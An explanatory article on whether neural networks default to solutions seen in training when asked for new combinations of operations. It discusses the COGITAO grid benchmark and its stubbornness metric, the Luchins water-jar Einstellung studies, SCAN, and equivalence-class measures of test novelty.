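# Do AI models fall back on solutions seen in training when a task is new, and how can this be measured?

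## What does it mean for a model to default to a familiar answer?

A machine-learning model given a new task sometimes produces the solution to an old one. Suppose researchers train a small neural network to change coloured shapes on a grid. The training data includes many examples of "move up", which moves a shape up one cell, and many of "rotate", which gives it a quarter turn. It also includes some pairs of operations carried out one after the other, but not "move up, then rotate". When the researchers test the network on that pair, it rotates the shape without moving it up. This output is wrong for the pair but would be fully correct for "rotate" alone.

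Researchers want to know how often models default to familiar answers and why, but ordinary test scores are little help because they show only that an answer was wrong. The question extends beyond toy grids to large language models, which may still give the famous solution to a famous riddle when one detail has been changed. The ideas are easier to explain with small networks, because researchers know every example a small network was trained on, while nobody outside the developer can list what a large language model was trained on.

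### Operations, sequences and new combinations

The example is based on *COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with a program that generates practically unlimited grid puzzles from 28 atomic transformations. Each atomic transformation is a single basic operation, such as moving an object up one cell, rotating it by 90 degrees or mirroring it. A transformation sequence is an ordered list of these, and its depth is its length, so "rotate" has depth 1 and "move up, then rotate" has depth 2. Since any operation can follow any other, there are 28<sup>k</sup> sequences of depth k, which gives 784 sequences of depth 2 and about 17 million of depth 5 (the figure printed in the paper is ten times as high, apparently by mistake).

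Along with the grid, the network receives a short code that names the operations in order, so it does not have to guess them. "T R" means "move up, then rotate", and "R T" means the reverse. Every letter of the code occurs in training, and only the arrangement is new. Compositional generalisation means carrying out a new combination of operations after training on other combinations of the same operations. A person who knows how to move a shape, how to rotate it and what "then" means can do both in either order without further teaching, and the benchmark tests whether a network can too.

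In-distribution (ID) test cases are of the kind seen in training, which here means trained sequences of transformations applied to new grids. Out-of-distribution (OOD) cases differ from the training data in some defined way, which needs to be stated each time because the label doesn't specify what changed. In one COGITAO setting, the networks train on single transformations and some pairs, and are tested on other pairs. In another, they train only on pairs. In a third, they train on singles and pairs and are tested on sequences of depth 3. The benchmark also includes OOD tests that use larger grids or more objects but no new sequences, so they don't test composition.

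Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues found a very large gap between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy in four kinds of network, each with about a million parameters and trained on 100,000 examples per experiment. When the training data included singles and pairs, the best network got 81.0 percent of ID cases right but 0.1 percent of the new pairs, and the other three scored 0.0 percent on the new pairs. Training on pairs alone gave the same OOD scores. At depth 3, the four networks scored between 4.0 and 8.3 percent.

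### Several failures, one score

These percentages are grid accuracy, the share of test cases in which every cell of the predicted grid is right. This strict measure is sensible for deciding whether a network has solved the task, but it is nearly useless for finding out what went wrong, because quite different failures all score zero.

A familiar answer is the output that a rule or solution seen in training would give for the current input. The network in the opening example gave such an answer. From here on, a model "defaults" when it gives a familiar answer to a task that calls for a different one. The familiar answer may have no steps in common with the request. For example, a network asked for "move up, then rotate" might move the shape to the right and mirror it, if it was trained on that pair of steps.

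A network may also follow the instruction imperfectly, by leaving out a step or taking the steps in the wrong order. Order matters in "mirror, then rotate", where reversing the two operations on a lopsided shape gives a result that is upside down relative to the right one. Order doesn't matter in the opening pair, because a shape that turns about its own centre ends up in the same place whether it moves before or after the turn.

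Other outputs match no rule, trained or untrained. For example, a shape may have missing cells, or a smear of colour may appear where there should be two shapes.

The boundaries between these failures depend on the training set. In the opening example, "rotate" was itself a training task, so a network that lost the first step of the instruction would produce the same grid as one that ignored the instruction and fell back on "rotate", and the output could not show which had happened. If the network had trained only on pairs of transformations, it would never have seen a rotation alone. To produce one, it would have had to separate rotation from the transformations it was always paired with. That would still be a failure, but it would be closer to composition than a perfect copy of a trained pair.

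Scoring cell by cell does not solve the problem. On a 10-by-10 grid with one five-cell shape on an empty background, the right output and the output of rotation alone differ in at most ten cells, so a network that defaults to rotation alone gets at least 90 percent of the cells right. A network that copies the input unchanged also gets at least 90 percent right, as does one that breaks the shape into five scattered cells.

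The difference matters to anyone trying to improve the network. A network that returns a flawless rotation can evidently find the object, turn it and redraw the rest of the grid. It goes wrong somewhere between reading the code and selecting an operation, so another 100,000 examples of rotation probably wouldn't help. A network whose output matches no rule may be unable to carry out the operations on that input at all. Even an exact match identifies only the result and leaves open how the network arrived at it.

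Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. In "ID bias", a network carries out an operation from training, such as a move to the right, when the test calls for a move up. In "structural composition failure", a network performs a trained sequence well but cannot take it apart and recombine the pieces. Both descriptions can fit the same error, because a network that cannot recombine the pieces may give a familiar answer instead. Researchers can count familiar answers by checking whether each OOD output matches a result that the trained sequences would give for the same input.

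### The water jars

Psychologists observed this behaviour in people long before anyone looked for it in neural networks. Shulman (1951), in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, traces the method to unpublished experiments in Berlin between 1925 and 1930, but the standard demonstration is Abraham Luchins's, from 1942. Luchins gave people three unmarked jars of known size, A, B and C, and asked them to measure out a given amount of water. After a warm-up, the first five problems can all be solved with the same roundabout formula, B − A − 2C, which means filling B, pouring off enough to fill A once and C twice, and keeping the rest. Later problems can also be solved with a shorter formula, A + C or A − C, except for the "extinction" problem, where only the shorter formula works. Sovansky and Ohlsson (2016) reprint the whole series in *When High WMC Promotes Mental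 Set*.

| Problem | Jar A | Jar B | Jar C | Wanted | B − A − 2C gives | Short solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (practice) | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | none |
| 7 (both work) | 15 | 39 | 3 | 18 | 18 | A + C |
| 8 (extinction) | 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42 | A − C |
| 10 (both work) | 14 | 36 | 8 | 6 | 6 | A − C |

Most people kept using the long formula when a short one would do. Shulman reports that in one group of college freshmen, the long formula accounted for 77 percent of solutions to the first two problems that allowed both. Luchins called the effect *Einstellung*, German for a mental set. Using a longer method that works is hardly a mistake, so the extinction problem, where the long formula fails, is a closer parallel to a network that defaults to a familiar answer. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* that many participants declared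 this problem insoluble, while a control group who received only that problem solved it quickly. Thomas, Didierjean and Kuhn add in *It is magic! How impossible solutions prevent the discovery of obvious ones?* that Luchins allowed two and a half minutes, which the people who failed spent trying the old formula again.

The effect gets stronger with practice, although Luchins thought that anything beyond a single practice problem made no difference. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, tested this with 81 undergraduates, who first solved 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice problems. Of those with no practice, 76 percent used the short method on both of the next two problems, compared with 22 percent after one practice problem and 7 percent after 40. The share who solved the extinction problem fell only among those who had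 done 20 or 40 practice problems. It was 95 percent with no practice, 100 percent after ten problems, 75 percent after 20 and 43 percent after 40.

The groups were small, around 14 people each, and results vary between laboratories. All of Crooks and McNeil's participants solved the extinction problem after five practice problems. When Sovansky and Ohlsson also used five practice problems, 68 percent of students with low working-memory capacity solved it, compared with 59 percent of those with high capacity, a difference that was not statistically significant. So there is no single human failure rate on this problem to compare with a network's score.

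The evidence also has a gap that readers of the AI literature will recognise. Crooks and McNeil marked answers to the extinction problem as correct or incorrect, so their results don't show how many of the incorrect ones came from the practised formula. At least one early researcher, Richard Christie, did count familiar answers by hand. In 1950 work that Shulman summarises, he found more attempts to use the long formula on the extinction problem among people who had first been frustrated by an unsolvable task.

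Even such a count can miss an obvious idea that blocks the solution without appearing in the answer. Thomas and colleagues showed students a card trick in which a queen passed from the deck to the magician's back pocket. The secret was a duplicate card, and 87.5 percent of one group worked it out. A second group first saw the magician seem to hide the card in his palm, and then saw that his hand was empty. Only 60 percent of them found the secret, yet most of those who failed did not propose the palmed card either. It is not known whether anything similar happens in a neural network, but a measure based on outputs alone could not detect it.

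Even skilled people can default to a familiar answer. Bilalić and colleagues gave strong chess players a position with a well-known five-move mate and a less familiar three-move mate, and asked them to find the shortest. Half of the International Masters, 18 percent of the Masters and none of the Candidate Masters found it. The researchers then moved one piece so that the familiar mate no longer worked, and every player who had missed the shorter mate found it. Eye-movement recordings from another group of Candidate Masters suggest why players had missed it. Those in this group said they were looking for something quicker, but their eyes kept returning to the squares of the solution they already had.

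The comparison with networks starts to fail here, because in people the familiar answer blocks an ability they have. The altered position showed that the chess players could find the short mate, and Luchins's control group showed that the same was true of the water jars. Nobody can run the same control on the network in the opening example, because without its training it can do nothing. Its high scores on "move up" and "rotate" show that it can do each one, but not that it could ever have combined them. On the other hand, Luchins's participants had to discover the method themselves, while the network's input spells out the right sequence. Its error is therefore either stranger than theirs or a sign that the network gets less information from the code than its designers suppose.

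### New commands from known words

Tests of neural networks on new combinations began with language rather than pictures. Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of simple navigation commands, each paired with the actions that carry it out. For example, "jump" becomes JUMP, and "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. They wanted to see whether networks could use new words as easily as people do. Someone who learns the adjective "daxy" can immediately understand any number of sentences that contain it.

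*Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) summarises the results. The networks were recurrent, meaning that they read the command one word at a time and then wrote out the actions. They were almost perfect when the commands were divided randomly into training and test sets. They did very badly on two other tests, one that required longer action sequences than those in training and one that used a word learned in isolation. In the second of these, the training data contain "jump" only by itself, alongside "walk", "run" and "look" in many combinations, and the test consists of commands such as "jump twice".

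A network that replied WALK WALK to "jump twice" would be giving a familiar answer, because that is the trained response to "walk twice". One that replied JUMP would have dropped a step, but it would also be giving the trained response to "jump", so the two kinds of error overlap here as they did in the grid example. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) attributes the failures to memorised biases that exist in the training set. In a sense the network has learned correctly, because "jump" never occurs with "twice" in that set.

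Some researchers questioned whether SCAN measured the right thing. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply, argues that a model can succeed on SCAN without generalising strongly. In *Rearranging the Familiar*, Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) split the data in new ways, so that the networks had already seen every word combined with others and only the arrangement was new, as in "jump around right". The networks generalised considerably more than before, but the three researchers still did not consider this generalisation compositional.

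Later work raised scores on SCAN. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues cite good results from specialised architectures, added training data and different training methods, with no agreement on which architecture is best. In 2019, Dessì and Baroni found that convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together instead of one at a time, did better than recurrent ones on new combinations. But Hupkes and colleagues report that the convolutional networks' remaining mistakes were unsystematic, a sign that they had not fully mastered any of the rules. Such a network could have the same accuracy on a SCAN test as one that always answers with a trained command, and the only way to tell them apart would be to compare their wrong answers with the trained ones.

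## What has the stubbornness metric found?

Networks trained on the COGITAO benchmark get almost no new pairs of operations right. To find out why, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues devised the stubbornness metric, the share of outputs on out-of-distribution tasks that match the result of applying some sequence of operations from training to the same grid. They report it for sixteen training runs of a single kind of network. In some runs most of these outputs matched a trained sequence and in others none did, so falling back on trained sequences explains only part of the gap in accuracy.

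### The gap in accuracy

The four networks in the main experiments process a grid in different ways. The plain transformer, the architecture behind most language models, treats each cell as a separate input. Grid-TF is a transformer with extra information about each cell's position and the object it belongs to. The pondering looped transformer passes the grid through the same layers repeatedly and learns when to stop, which should suit tasks made of successive steps. LLaDA, a diffusion model, starts from a blank output and fills it in over 32 rounds.

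The gap is clearest in the looped transformer, which got 81 percent of trained cases right but almost none of the new pairs. Its accuracy on trained sequences was similar after training on pairs alone (79 percent) and in the depth-3 setting (82 percent), where it got 7.2 percent of the new sequences right. The plain transformer's failure is less informative because it averaged less than 30 percent even on trained sequences, so it had evidently not learned the task it was supposed to generalise from.

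At depth 3, accuracy on new sequences also varied widely depending on the operations involved. LLaDA got 24.5 percent of the new sequences right when they combined recolouring, padding and filling holes, but only 1.2 percent when they combined moving up, rotating and mirroring. It got more than 90 percent of the trained sequences right with both sets of operations.

The four networks did better on some unfamiliar test grids. When the grids held three or four objects instead of one or two, and the operation was the same as in training, they averaged between 79 and 90 percent. However, none of them could rotate an object larger than those in the training set. The stubbornness metric isn't useful in these tests because the trained operation is also the right one.

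Results from a fifth network, which is convolutional, show that carrying out an operation and selecting it from the code are separate skills. The network got more than 99 percent of ID cases right when it had only one operation to learn and the test differed from training only by including extra objects. When it had to choose among several sequences, its average never exceeded about 12 percent, even on sequences it had been trained on. In this network, the code reaches only the final layers, after most of the grid processing is done.

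The near-zero scores on new pairs also depend on which pairs the researchers held out. In an earlier version of the paper, the fourth of five experiments tested the networks on mirroring a shape and then extending its outline in another colour. The training data contained the same two operations in reverse order, which produces the same grid. The three networks scored between 70 and 96 percent on this held-out pair, but 0.0 percent on those in the other four experiments. In the February 2026 version, every network scores 0.0 percent in the fourth experiment as well.

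Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues took the high scores as a sign that the networks had recognised that the order didn't matter. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) offer a less favourable explanation in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*. They found that direct models, which are trained to output only the final result, succeed on new sequences mainly when the training set includes an equivalent one.

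### Sixteen runs of one network

The stubbornness scores come from a follow-up experiment with Grid-TF, in which Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues checked whether the networks had simply been trained too little. Across runs, they increased the number of distinct examples from 100,000 to 1 million and reduced the number of passes through them from 100 to 10, so every run processed 10 million examples in total, ten times as many as in the main experiments.

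The researchers tested two groups of operations. The first was the familiar set of moving up, rotating and mirroring. The second contained only moves in different directions, which the networks learn very easily one at a time. Each group was tested on new pairs (the paper's setting C1) and on sequences of depth 3 (setting C3). Results in the table are percentages.

| Test | Operations | Distinct examples | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Stubbornness |
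|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs | up, rotate, mirror | 100,000 | 53.7 | 0.0 | 11.8 |
| | | 250,000 | 77.9 | 0.1 | 16.6 |
| | | 500,000 | 45.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | | 1,000,000 | 77.3 | 0.0 | 73.3 |
| New pairs | moves only | 100,000 | 78.0 | 36.0 | 0.0 |
| | | 250,000 | 71.3 | 50.7 | 0.0 |
| | | 500,000 | 50.3 | 34.1 | 0.0 |
| | | 1,000,000 | 76.4 | 29.8 | 0.0 |
| Depth 3 | up, rotate, mirror | 100,000 | 44.9 | 5.9 | 30.7 |
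| | | 250,000 | 99.8 | 1.2 | 52.4 |
| | | 500,000 | 67.2 | 0.9 | 61.0 |
| | | 1,000,000 | 46.2 | 3.6 | 51.4 |
| Depth 3 | moves only | 100,000 | 79.1 | 17.8 | 88.8 |
| | | 250,000 | 75.2 | 8.3 | 74.1 |
| | | 500,000 | 63.1 | 26.6 | 76.0 |
| | | 1,000,000 | 60.0 | 30.2 | 75.1 |

The first group of rows best shows why the metric is useful. The runs with 100,000 and 1 million examples both got none of the new pairs right, and both got 91.6 percent of cells right. When the researchers counted only cells that belong to an object, the scores were 29.3 and 29.8 percent. The two networks were almost equally inaccurate on the new pair, but one gave a familiar answer in 12 percent of cases and the other in 73 percent.

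Skill on the trained sequences doesn't explain the difference. The networks trained on 250,000 and 1 million examples had almost the same ID accuracy, but their stubbornness scores were 16.6 and 73.3 percent. The network trained on 500,000 examples failed every time but never gave a familiar answer.

More data did not reliably increase or reduce defaulting. In the depth-3 test with rotation and mirroring, the score doubled as the dataset grew from 100,000 to 500,000 examples, then fell. With moves only, the score was highest for the smallest dataset and stayed at about 75 percent for the others. The experiment was designed to test whether more data would close the accuracy gap, and more data did not close it.

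### Near misses on pairs of moves

When the new pairs consisted only of moves, Grid-TF got between 30 and 51 percent right and never gave a familiar answer. Its errors look like small drawing mistakes. In each run, at least 99.4 percent of all cells and at least 92 percent of object cells were right. Even in the run with the lowest accuracy, the wrong grids must have had nearly 90 percent of their object cells right on average. That figure would be much lower if the network had moved the objects to the wrong place, because a solid three-by-three square that is one cell out of place covers only six of the nine cells it should.

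The network therefore seems to have usually selected the right combination but made small mistakes in carrying it out. This is hard to reconcile with Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues' conclusion that the stubbornness results show no capacity for compositional generalisation. They acknowledge signs of generalisation in the moves-only experiment, but attribute the remaining gap to a structural inability of the architecture.

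### Familiar answers at depth 3

Defaulting was much more consistent in the depth-3 tests, where all eight runs had stubbornness scores above 30 percent. In the four runs with moves only, the scores were between 74 and 89 percent. In three of those four, accuracy and stubbornness add up to more than 100 percent, because a correct output can also match a trained sequence.

That overlap cannot fully explain the high scores. Even if every correct answer also counted as stubborn, subtracting accuracy from stubbornness would leave wrong answers that matched a trained sequence in 45 to 71 percent of all cases with moves only, and in 25 to 60 percent with rotation and mirroring. So in these runs the network often gave a familiar answer when the task called for a different one.

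Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues give the depth-3 tests as their example of structural composition failure, in which a network performs sequences well but cannot recombine their pieces. The run with 250,000 examples fits that description best. It got 99.8 percent of trained singles and pairs right but only 1.2 percent of the new sequences, and about half of its outputs matched a trained one.

A simpler possibility is that the network ignores the third operation. The code that names the operations always has four slots, and the researchers fill unused slots with a token that means "do nothing". If the filler comes after the operations, as is usual, the third slot never contained an operation during training at depths 1 and 2, so a network could ignore it without making mistakes in training. Given "move up, rotate, mirror", such a network would move the shape up, rotate it and stop, which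 is the correct response to the trained pair "move up, rotate".

A network that ignored the third slot would be failing to process a longer instruction, and it would score high on stubbornness even if it could combine any two operations. The researchers could test for this by recording which trained sequence each output matches. If the network was ignoring the third slot, the match would always be the sequence made of the first two operations in the request. But the published score shows only that an output matched a trained sequence, and Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues don't give separate counts for ID bias and structural composition failure.

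### How much the scores depend on chance

Each row of the table reports a single figure without an error bar, and results from this architecture can vary widely with the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights. In the main experiments, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues trained each network three times. Grid-TF averaged 43.5 percent on the trained sequences of moving up, rotating and mirroring, with a standard error of 16.9 points, which means its best and worst runs were at least 50 points apart. The researchers say the seed's effect is at most 15 percent, which seems too low. If stubbornness varies as much as accuracy does, the jump from 0.0 to 73.3 percent may have nothing to do with the amount of data.

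Another weakness of the new-pair test with rotation is that the researchers held out only one combination, "move up, then rotate", so every OOD case uses it. Testing a thousand grids gives a precise estimate of how a particular network responds to that code, but little evidence of how it would respond to another. If a network happened to learn to treat "move up, then rotate" as "rotate", it would give a familiar answer almost every time.

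The choice of network to test may also have affected the scores. In their general training procedure, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues saved versions of each network during training, then selected for testing the one with the lowest loss on a separate set of OOD cases. Loss is a measure of error that penalises confident mistakes heavily. A version that confidently produced a flawless rotation where the task called for something else would have a high loss, so the researchers would be more likely to select a version that made less confident predictions. If they followed the same procedure in the follow-up, it could have lowered some of the stubbornness scores. It might also explain why several of the chosen networks did poorly on the trained sequences despite their long training.

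None of this casts much doubt on the depth-3 result, which appeared in eight separate runs with two groups of operations. The new-pair results are weaker evidence. They show that Grid-TF can fail with or without defaulting, but not how often each happens. The other three architectures have no stubbornness scores.

### Larger networks

A network with a million parameters is tiny by current standards, and other researchers had suggested that larger ones learn to compose. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues therefore trained looped transformers with and without the pondering mechanism at 1, 5 and 25 million parameters, using 100,000 training examples for each of the new-pair and depth-3 settings. The larger models showed no noticeable improvement in OOD accuracy.

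Even the largest network tested is thousands of times smaller than a large language model, and the amount of data did not grow with the network. The test also measured only accuracy. A larger network might execute each operation more cleanly and so produce perfect familiar answers where a smaller one produces garbled grids, which would raise its stubbornness score while its accuracy stayed at zero.

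### A trial with language models

Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues also gave COGITAO puzzles to leading language models of the time, without training them on the benchmark. Each prompt contained five worked examples, with input and output grids and labels for the operations, followed by a new grid and the operations to apply to it. In this trial, a combination of operations counts as "seen" if it appears in the prompt's examples. For unseen combinations, the researchers also told the model in the prompt that the exact combination was new and that it should work out what each operation did independently.

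Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model that has since been superseded, solved 39 of 50 puzzles with seen combinations and 14 of 50 with unseen ones when the labels named the operations in plain words, such as "translate_up". The difference is too large to be due to chance, even with so few puzzles. Mistakes in copying long grids can't be the main reason either, because the model had to write out grids in both conditions.

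The drop resembles the one in the small networks, and Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues write that the language models have "similar failure modes". But their results table gives only accuracy. The 36 wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro might be exactly what the example sequences would have produced, or they might have one operation missing or a few incorrect cells.

The researchers could easily have checked whether the model had repeated a combination of operations from the prompt. They had the five examples and the program that carries out the operations, so they could have applied each example's sequence to the test grid and compared the result with the model's answer. Even without a match, the model might have fallen back on something from its original training data, which this check could not detect.

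## When does a stubbornness score mislead?

COGITAO identifies a task by its code, so "move up, then rotate" counts as new if that code never appeared in training. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues require that the training and test lists share no codes. However, the stubbornness metric compares grids, and two different codes can produce the same grid. A correct answer may therefore count as stubborn, and a network may solve a "new" task by repeating an old one. The metric can also understate stubbornness, and a network that falls back on trained sequences every time may score zero.

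### Correct answers that count as stubborn

In the moves-only run at depth 3 with 100,000 training examples, accuracy and stubbornness add up to 106.6 percent (17.8 + 88.8), so at least 6.6 percent of outputs were both correct and stubborn. The minimum overlap is 2.6 percent for the run with 500,000 examples and 5.3 percent for the run with 1 million.

The cause must be moves that cancel out. "Up, down, right" leaves a shape one cell to the right, where the trained single move "right" would put it. Three one-cell moves always leave the shape an odd number of steps from its starting point, while two moves leave it an even number away. A correct answer at depth 3 can therefore match the result of a single move but not of two moves, and it does so only when two of the three moves cancel.

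Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues don't list the moves they used, but each of their other composition experiments has three operations, so this one probably does too. Any three of the four directions include an opposite pair. Suppose the moves were up, down and right. If a sequence may repeat a move, there are 27 sequences of depth 3, and 12 of them (44 percent) amount to a single move: six orderings of "up, down, right", three of "up, up, down" and three of "down, down, up". Accuracy in these runs never rose much above 30 percent, so every correct answer could have come from a sequence that amounts to a familiar single move.

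The new pairs of moves are better evidence of composition. Grid-TF's stubbornness score on those pairs was zero, so none of its correct outputs matched a trained sequence.

Symmetrical objects create the same overlap when the operations are rotations and mirrorings. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues left out any operation that always duplicates a combination of others, but they acknowledge that different sequences can still give the same result on a symmetrical object. Suppose a test of "move up, then rotate" has ten grids with one object each, and six objects are lopsided while four are solid squares, which look the same after a quarter turn. For the squares, the right output is the same as the output of "move up", a trained task.

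| What the network does | Correct (all ten) | Stubborn (all ten) | Correct (six lopsided) | Stubborn (six lopsided) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves up, then rotates | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Only moves up | 4 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Only moves up, with one wrong cell each time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network in the top row gets every answer right but still has a stubbornness score of 40 percent. The network below it is 40 percent accurate even though it never rotates anything. Removing the squares from the test corrects both scores.

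Removing squares is not always enough. An L with two equal arms has a diagonal line of symmetry, so in two of its four orientations a quarter turn gives the same shape as mirroring. In those orientations, "move up, then rotate" gives the same result as the trained pair "move up, then mirror". But COGITAO's composition tests put two objects in every grid, and the grid matches only if both objects do. If 40 percent of objects were ambiguous in the same way, only 16 percent of grids would be.

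This objection does not apply to the most striking score in the new-pair tests, 73.3 percent for the run with 1 million examples. That network got none of the new pairs right, so correct answers could not have inflated its stubbornness score.

### Familiar answers that go uncounted

The bottom row of the table shows the opposite weakness. A match has to be exact, so a familiar answer with a single wrong cell isn't counted. This weakness and the problems caused by the choice of training sequences are inferred from the metric's definition, and nobody has measured how much they affected the published scores.

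The effect could be large. A 20-by-20 grid, the size in COGITAO's composition tests, has 400 cells. If each cell has an independent 1-in-400 chance of being wrong, a network that always defaulted would have a stubbornness score of only about 37 percent, because the other grids would contain at least one error. Having two objects lowers the score further, because a network that applies one trained sequence to the left-hand object and another to the right-hand one will usually match neither sequence on the full grid.

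Dividing the stubbornness score by accuracy on trained sequences (ID accuracy) roughly corrects for drawing mistakes, because ID accuracy measures how often the network can draw a familiar answer correctly. For the new pairs with rotation and mirroring, the run with 1 million examples had a stubbornness score of 73.3 percent and an ID accuracy of 77.3 percent. The ratio is about 95 percent, so the network may have been defaulting to trained sequences almost every time. For the run with 100,000 examples, the ratio is only 22 percent, so drawing mistakes don't explain the difference in stubbornness between the two runs.

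The correction is rough because ID accuracy averages over all the trained sequences, and a network may default to the ones it draws best. In the moves-only run with 100,000 examples at depth 3, stubbornness was higher than ID accuracy, so the ratio was above 100 percent.

### The list of trained sequences

A longer training list gives an output more chances to match. In the runs with stubbornness scores, the list had 7 to 12 sequences, depending on the setting and on whether it included pairs such as "up, up". A network trained on all 28 of COGITAO's operations and all their pairs would have a list of 812. Almost any output that one or two operations could produce would then count as stubborn, even if the network had only misread the code. Scores from different training sets are therefore hard to compare.

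The list of training tasks also determines whether a skipped step counts toward the stubbornness score. A network that always skips the move in "move up, then rotate" scores 100 percent on lopsided objects if "rotate" was a training task, and zero if it trained only on pairs of operations. All sixteen published scores come from settings whose training tasks included single operations, so skipped steps could have raised them.

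Even a network that copies its input unchanged can count as stubborn. If the training list contains "up, down", whose two moves cancel, the network's output matches the result of that sequence on every grid.

### One function with several names

Pruthi and colleagues study this overlap from the side of accuracy. They call two sequences equivalent if they give the same output for every input in a given set. In their notation, F is a sequence of operations, S is the set of inputs, and the equivalence class of F contains every sequence that does the same job:

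[F]<sub>S</sub> = {F′ : F′(x) = F(x) for all x in S}

They then measure how much of a test is new in name only. The degree of shared equivalence, δ<sub>equiv</sub>, is

δ<sub>equiv</sub> = (test sequences whose class contains a training sequence) ÷ (all test sequences)

Every test sequence requires a function the model has never learned when the value is 0, and has a matching sequence in the training data when the value is 1.

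Their experiments use strings of six letters and small transformers, most with three layers. In one dataset, the operations are six lookup tables that each replace every letter with another. Because the tables are random, each sequence almost certainly produces a different substitution, and a check on 1,000 strings found no duplicates. Direct models, which output only the final result, applied the training sequences to new strings with 90 to 100 percent accuracy. On new sequences, they scored zero at every depth from 2 to 6.

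Pruthi and colleagues then added an operation that does nothing, and accuracy on new sequences became nearly perfect. Six tables and one blank have 5,040 possible orders but only 720 distinct effects, because moving the blank changes nothing, so each function can be written as seven different sequences. With a random split that puts 80 percent of the sequences in training, about 90 percent of the test sequences have at least four of their six equivalents in the training set. The models needed about that many, since they had to see four or five equivalent sequences before they could handle the rest.

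The lookup tables come from *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues, 2023), in which many different sequences compute the same function. In one set-up, each of five positions can hold any of four tables or a blank, which gives 3,125 sequences but only 1,365 different functions. In another, direct models failed to generalise to new sequences even after training on 2,000 of 3,125, though they scored well above zero. Pruthi and colleagues attribute the remaining accuracy to blanks, which let different sequences compute the same function, and to an average that included the trained sequences.

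Even without blanks, two sequences of ordinary operations can be twins for some inputs and not for others. Pruthi and colleagues' other dataset has six string operations, including "sort"; "filter", which keeps only the vowels; and "mode", which returns the most frequent letter, or the alphabetically first in a tie. Given "orange", both "filter, mode, sort" and "mode, sort, filter" return "a". Given "pencil", "filter, mode, sort" returns "e", while "mode, sort, filter" picks "c" and then deletes it, leaving an empty string.

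To handle such partial twins, the researchers ran every pair of sequences on 1,000 random inputs and linked two sequences if their outputs agreed at least 1 percent of the time. They put sequences joined by a chain of links in the same class, which sorted 720 sequences into 14 classes at depth 6. Direct models got 0.4 percent of cases right when training and test shared no classes, 10 percent when half the test sequences were in shared classes, 45 percent when 70 percent were, and 78 percent when all were. Accuracy did not reach 100 percent because some classes were too small to learn from and many twins agree only some of the time.

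The choice of a 1 percent threshold matters a great deal, as a separate check with different thresholds shows.

| Agreement needed to link two sequences | Accuracy, no classes shared | Accuracy, all classes shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

When only near-perfect twins are removed from the test, the model reaches 84 percent accuracy on supposedly new functions. Pruthi and colleagues argue that much of this accuracy comes from weaker twins that remain on both sides of the split. A researcher who overlooked these weaker twins might conclude from the score that the model composes.

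The low scores at the top of the table may have another cause. The researchers describe one class whose sequences usually end with a joining operation and then a letter shift, and another whose sequences end with two particular joining operations. Holding out a whole class also withholds certain endings, so a model may fail because the arrangement is unfamiliar, even if the function isn't. The zero scores with lookup tables are stronger evidence because that split was random.

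Direct models can still sometimes learn a new function. Ramesh and colleagues combined 25 lookup tables with 25 ways of reordering the string, and a direct model trained on 250 of the 625 combinations could handle all of them. These combinations have no twins, because both the table and the order can be identified from the outputs. Reordering a string of identical letters has no effect, so the outputs for such strings show which table was applied, and the outputs for other strings then show the order. Ramesh and colleagues suspect this case is easier because one operation changes the letters and the other only their positions. Pruthi and colleagues are right that twins account for most of the success in their own experiments, but their conclusion that direct models fail on new functions is too broad.

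### Where each operation appeared in training

A model may also fail on a new sequence because it has rarely met an operation in that place. Pruthi and colleagues measure this with module coverage, "module" being their word for a single operation. They compare how often each operation occupies each position in the test and in training, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

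KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ<sub>i</sub> P(i) log (P(i) ÷ Q(i))

The divergence is zero when the training and test distributions match. If operation B comes first in half of the test sequences but a tenth of the training sequences, and A comes first in the rest, the divergence for that position is 0.51, using natural logarithms. If B never comes first in training, the divergence is infinite.

The position-wise shift is the average over all k positions, where T<sub>j</sub> is the operation at position j:

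D<sub>pos</sub> = (1/k) Σ<sub>j</sub> KL(P<sub>test</sub>(T<sub>j</sub>) ‖ P<sub>train</sub>(T<sub>j</sub>))

The pair-wise shift compares how often one operation, T, comes directly before another, T′:

D<sub>pair</sub> = KL(P<sub>test</sub>(T, T′) ‖ P<sub>train</sub>(T, T′))

Accuracy fell steadily as the researchers increased the position-wise shift, both in direct models and in step-by-step models, which write out the intermediate results. Part of the fall occurred because the more skewed training sets also contained fewer distinct sequences. With the string operations, a smaller but still significant effect remained after the researchers corrected for this.

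These measures help explain what COGITAO's settings test. If the third slot of the code never held an operation in training, the position-wise shift at depth 3 is infinite. The pair-wise shift is infinite in the new-pair tests because a new sequence at depth 2 is a new pair. To test new combinations without either shift being infinite, researchers need longer sequences, in which every neighbouring pair can occur in training even though the whole sequence is new. Models can still succeed on unseen pairs, as step-by-step models did nearly perfectly with new pairs of lookup tables.

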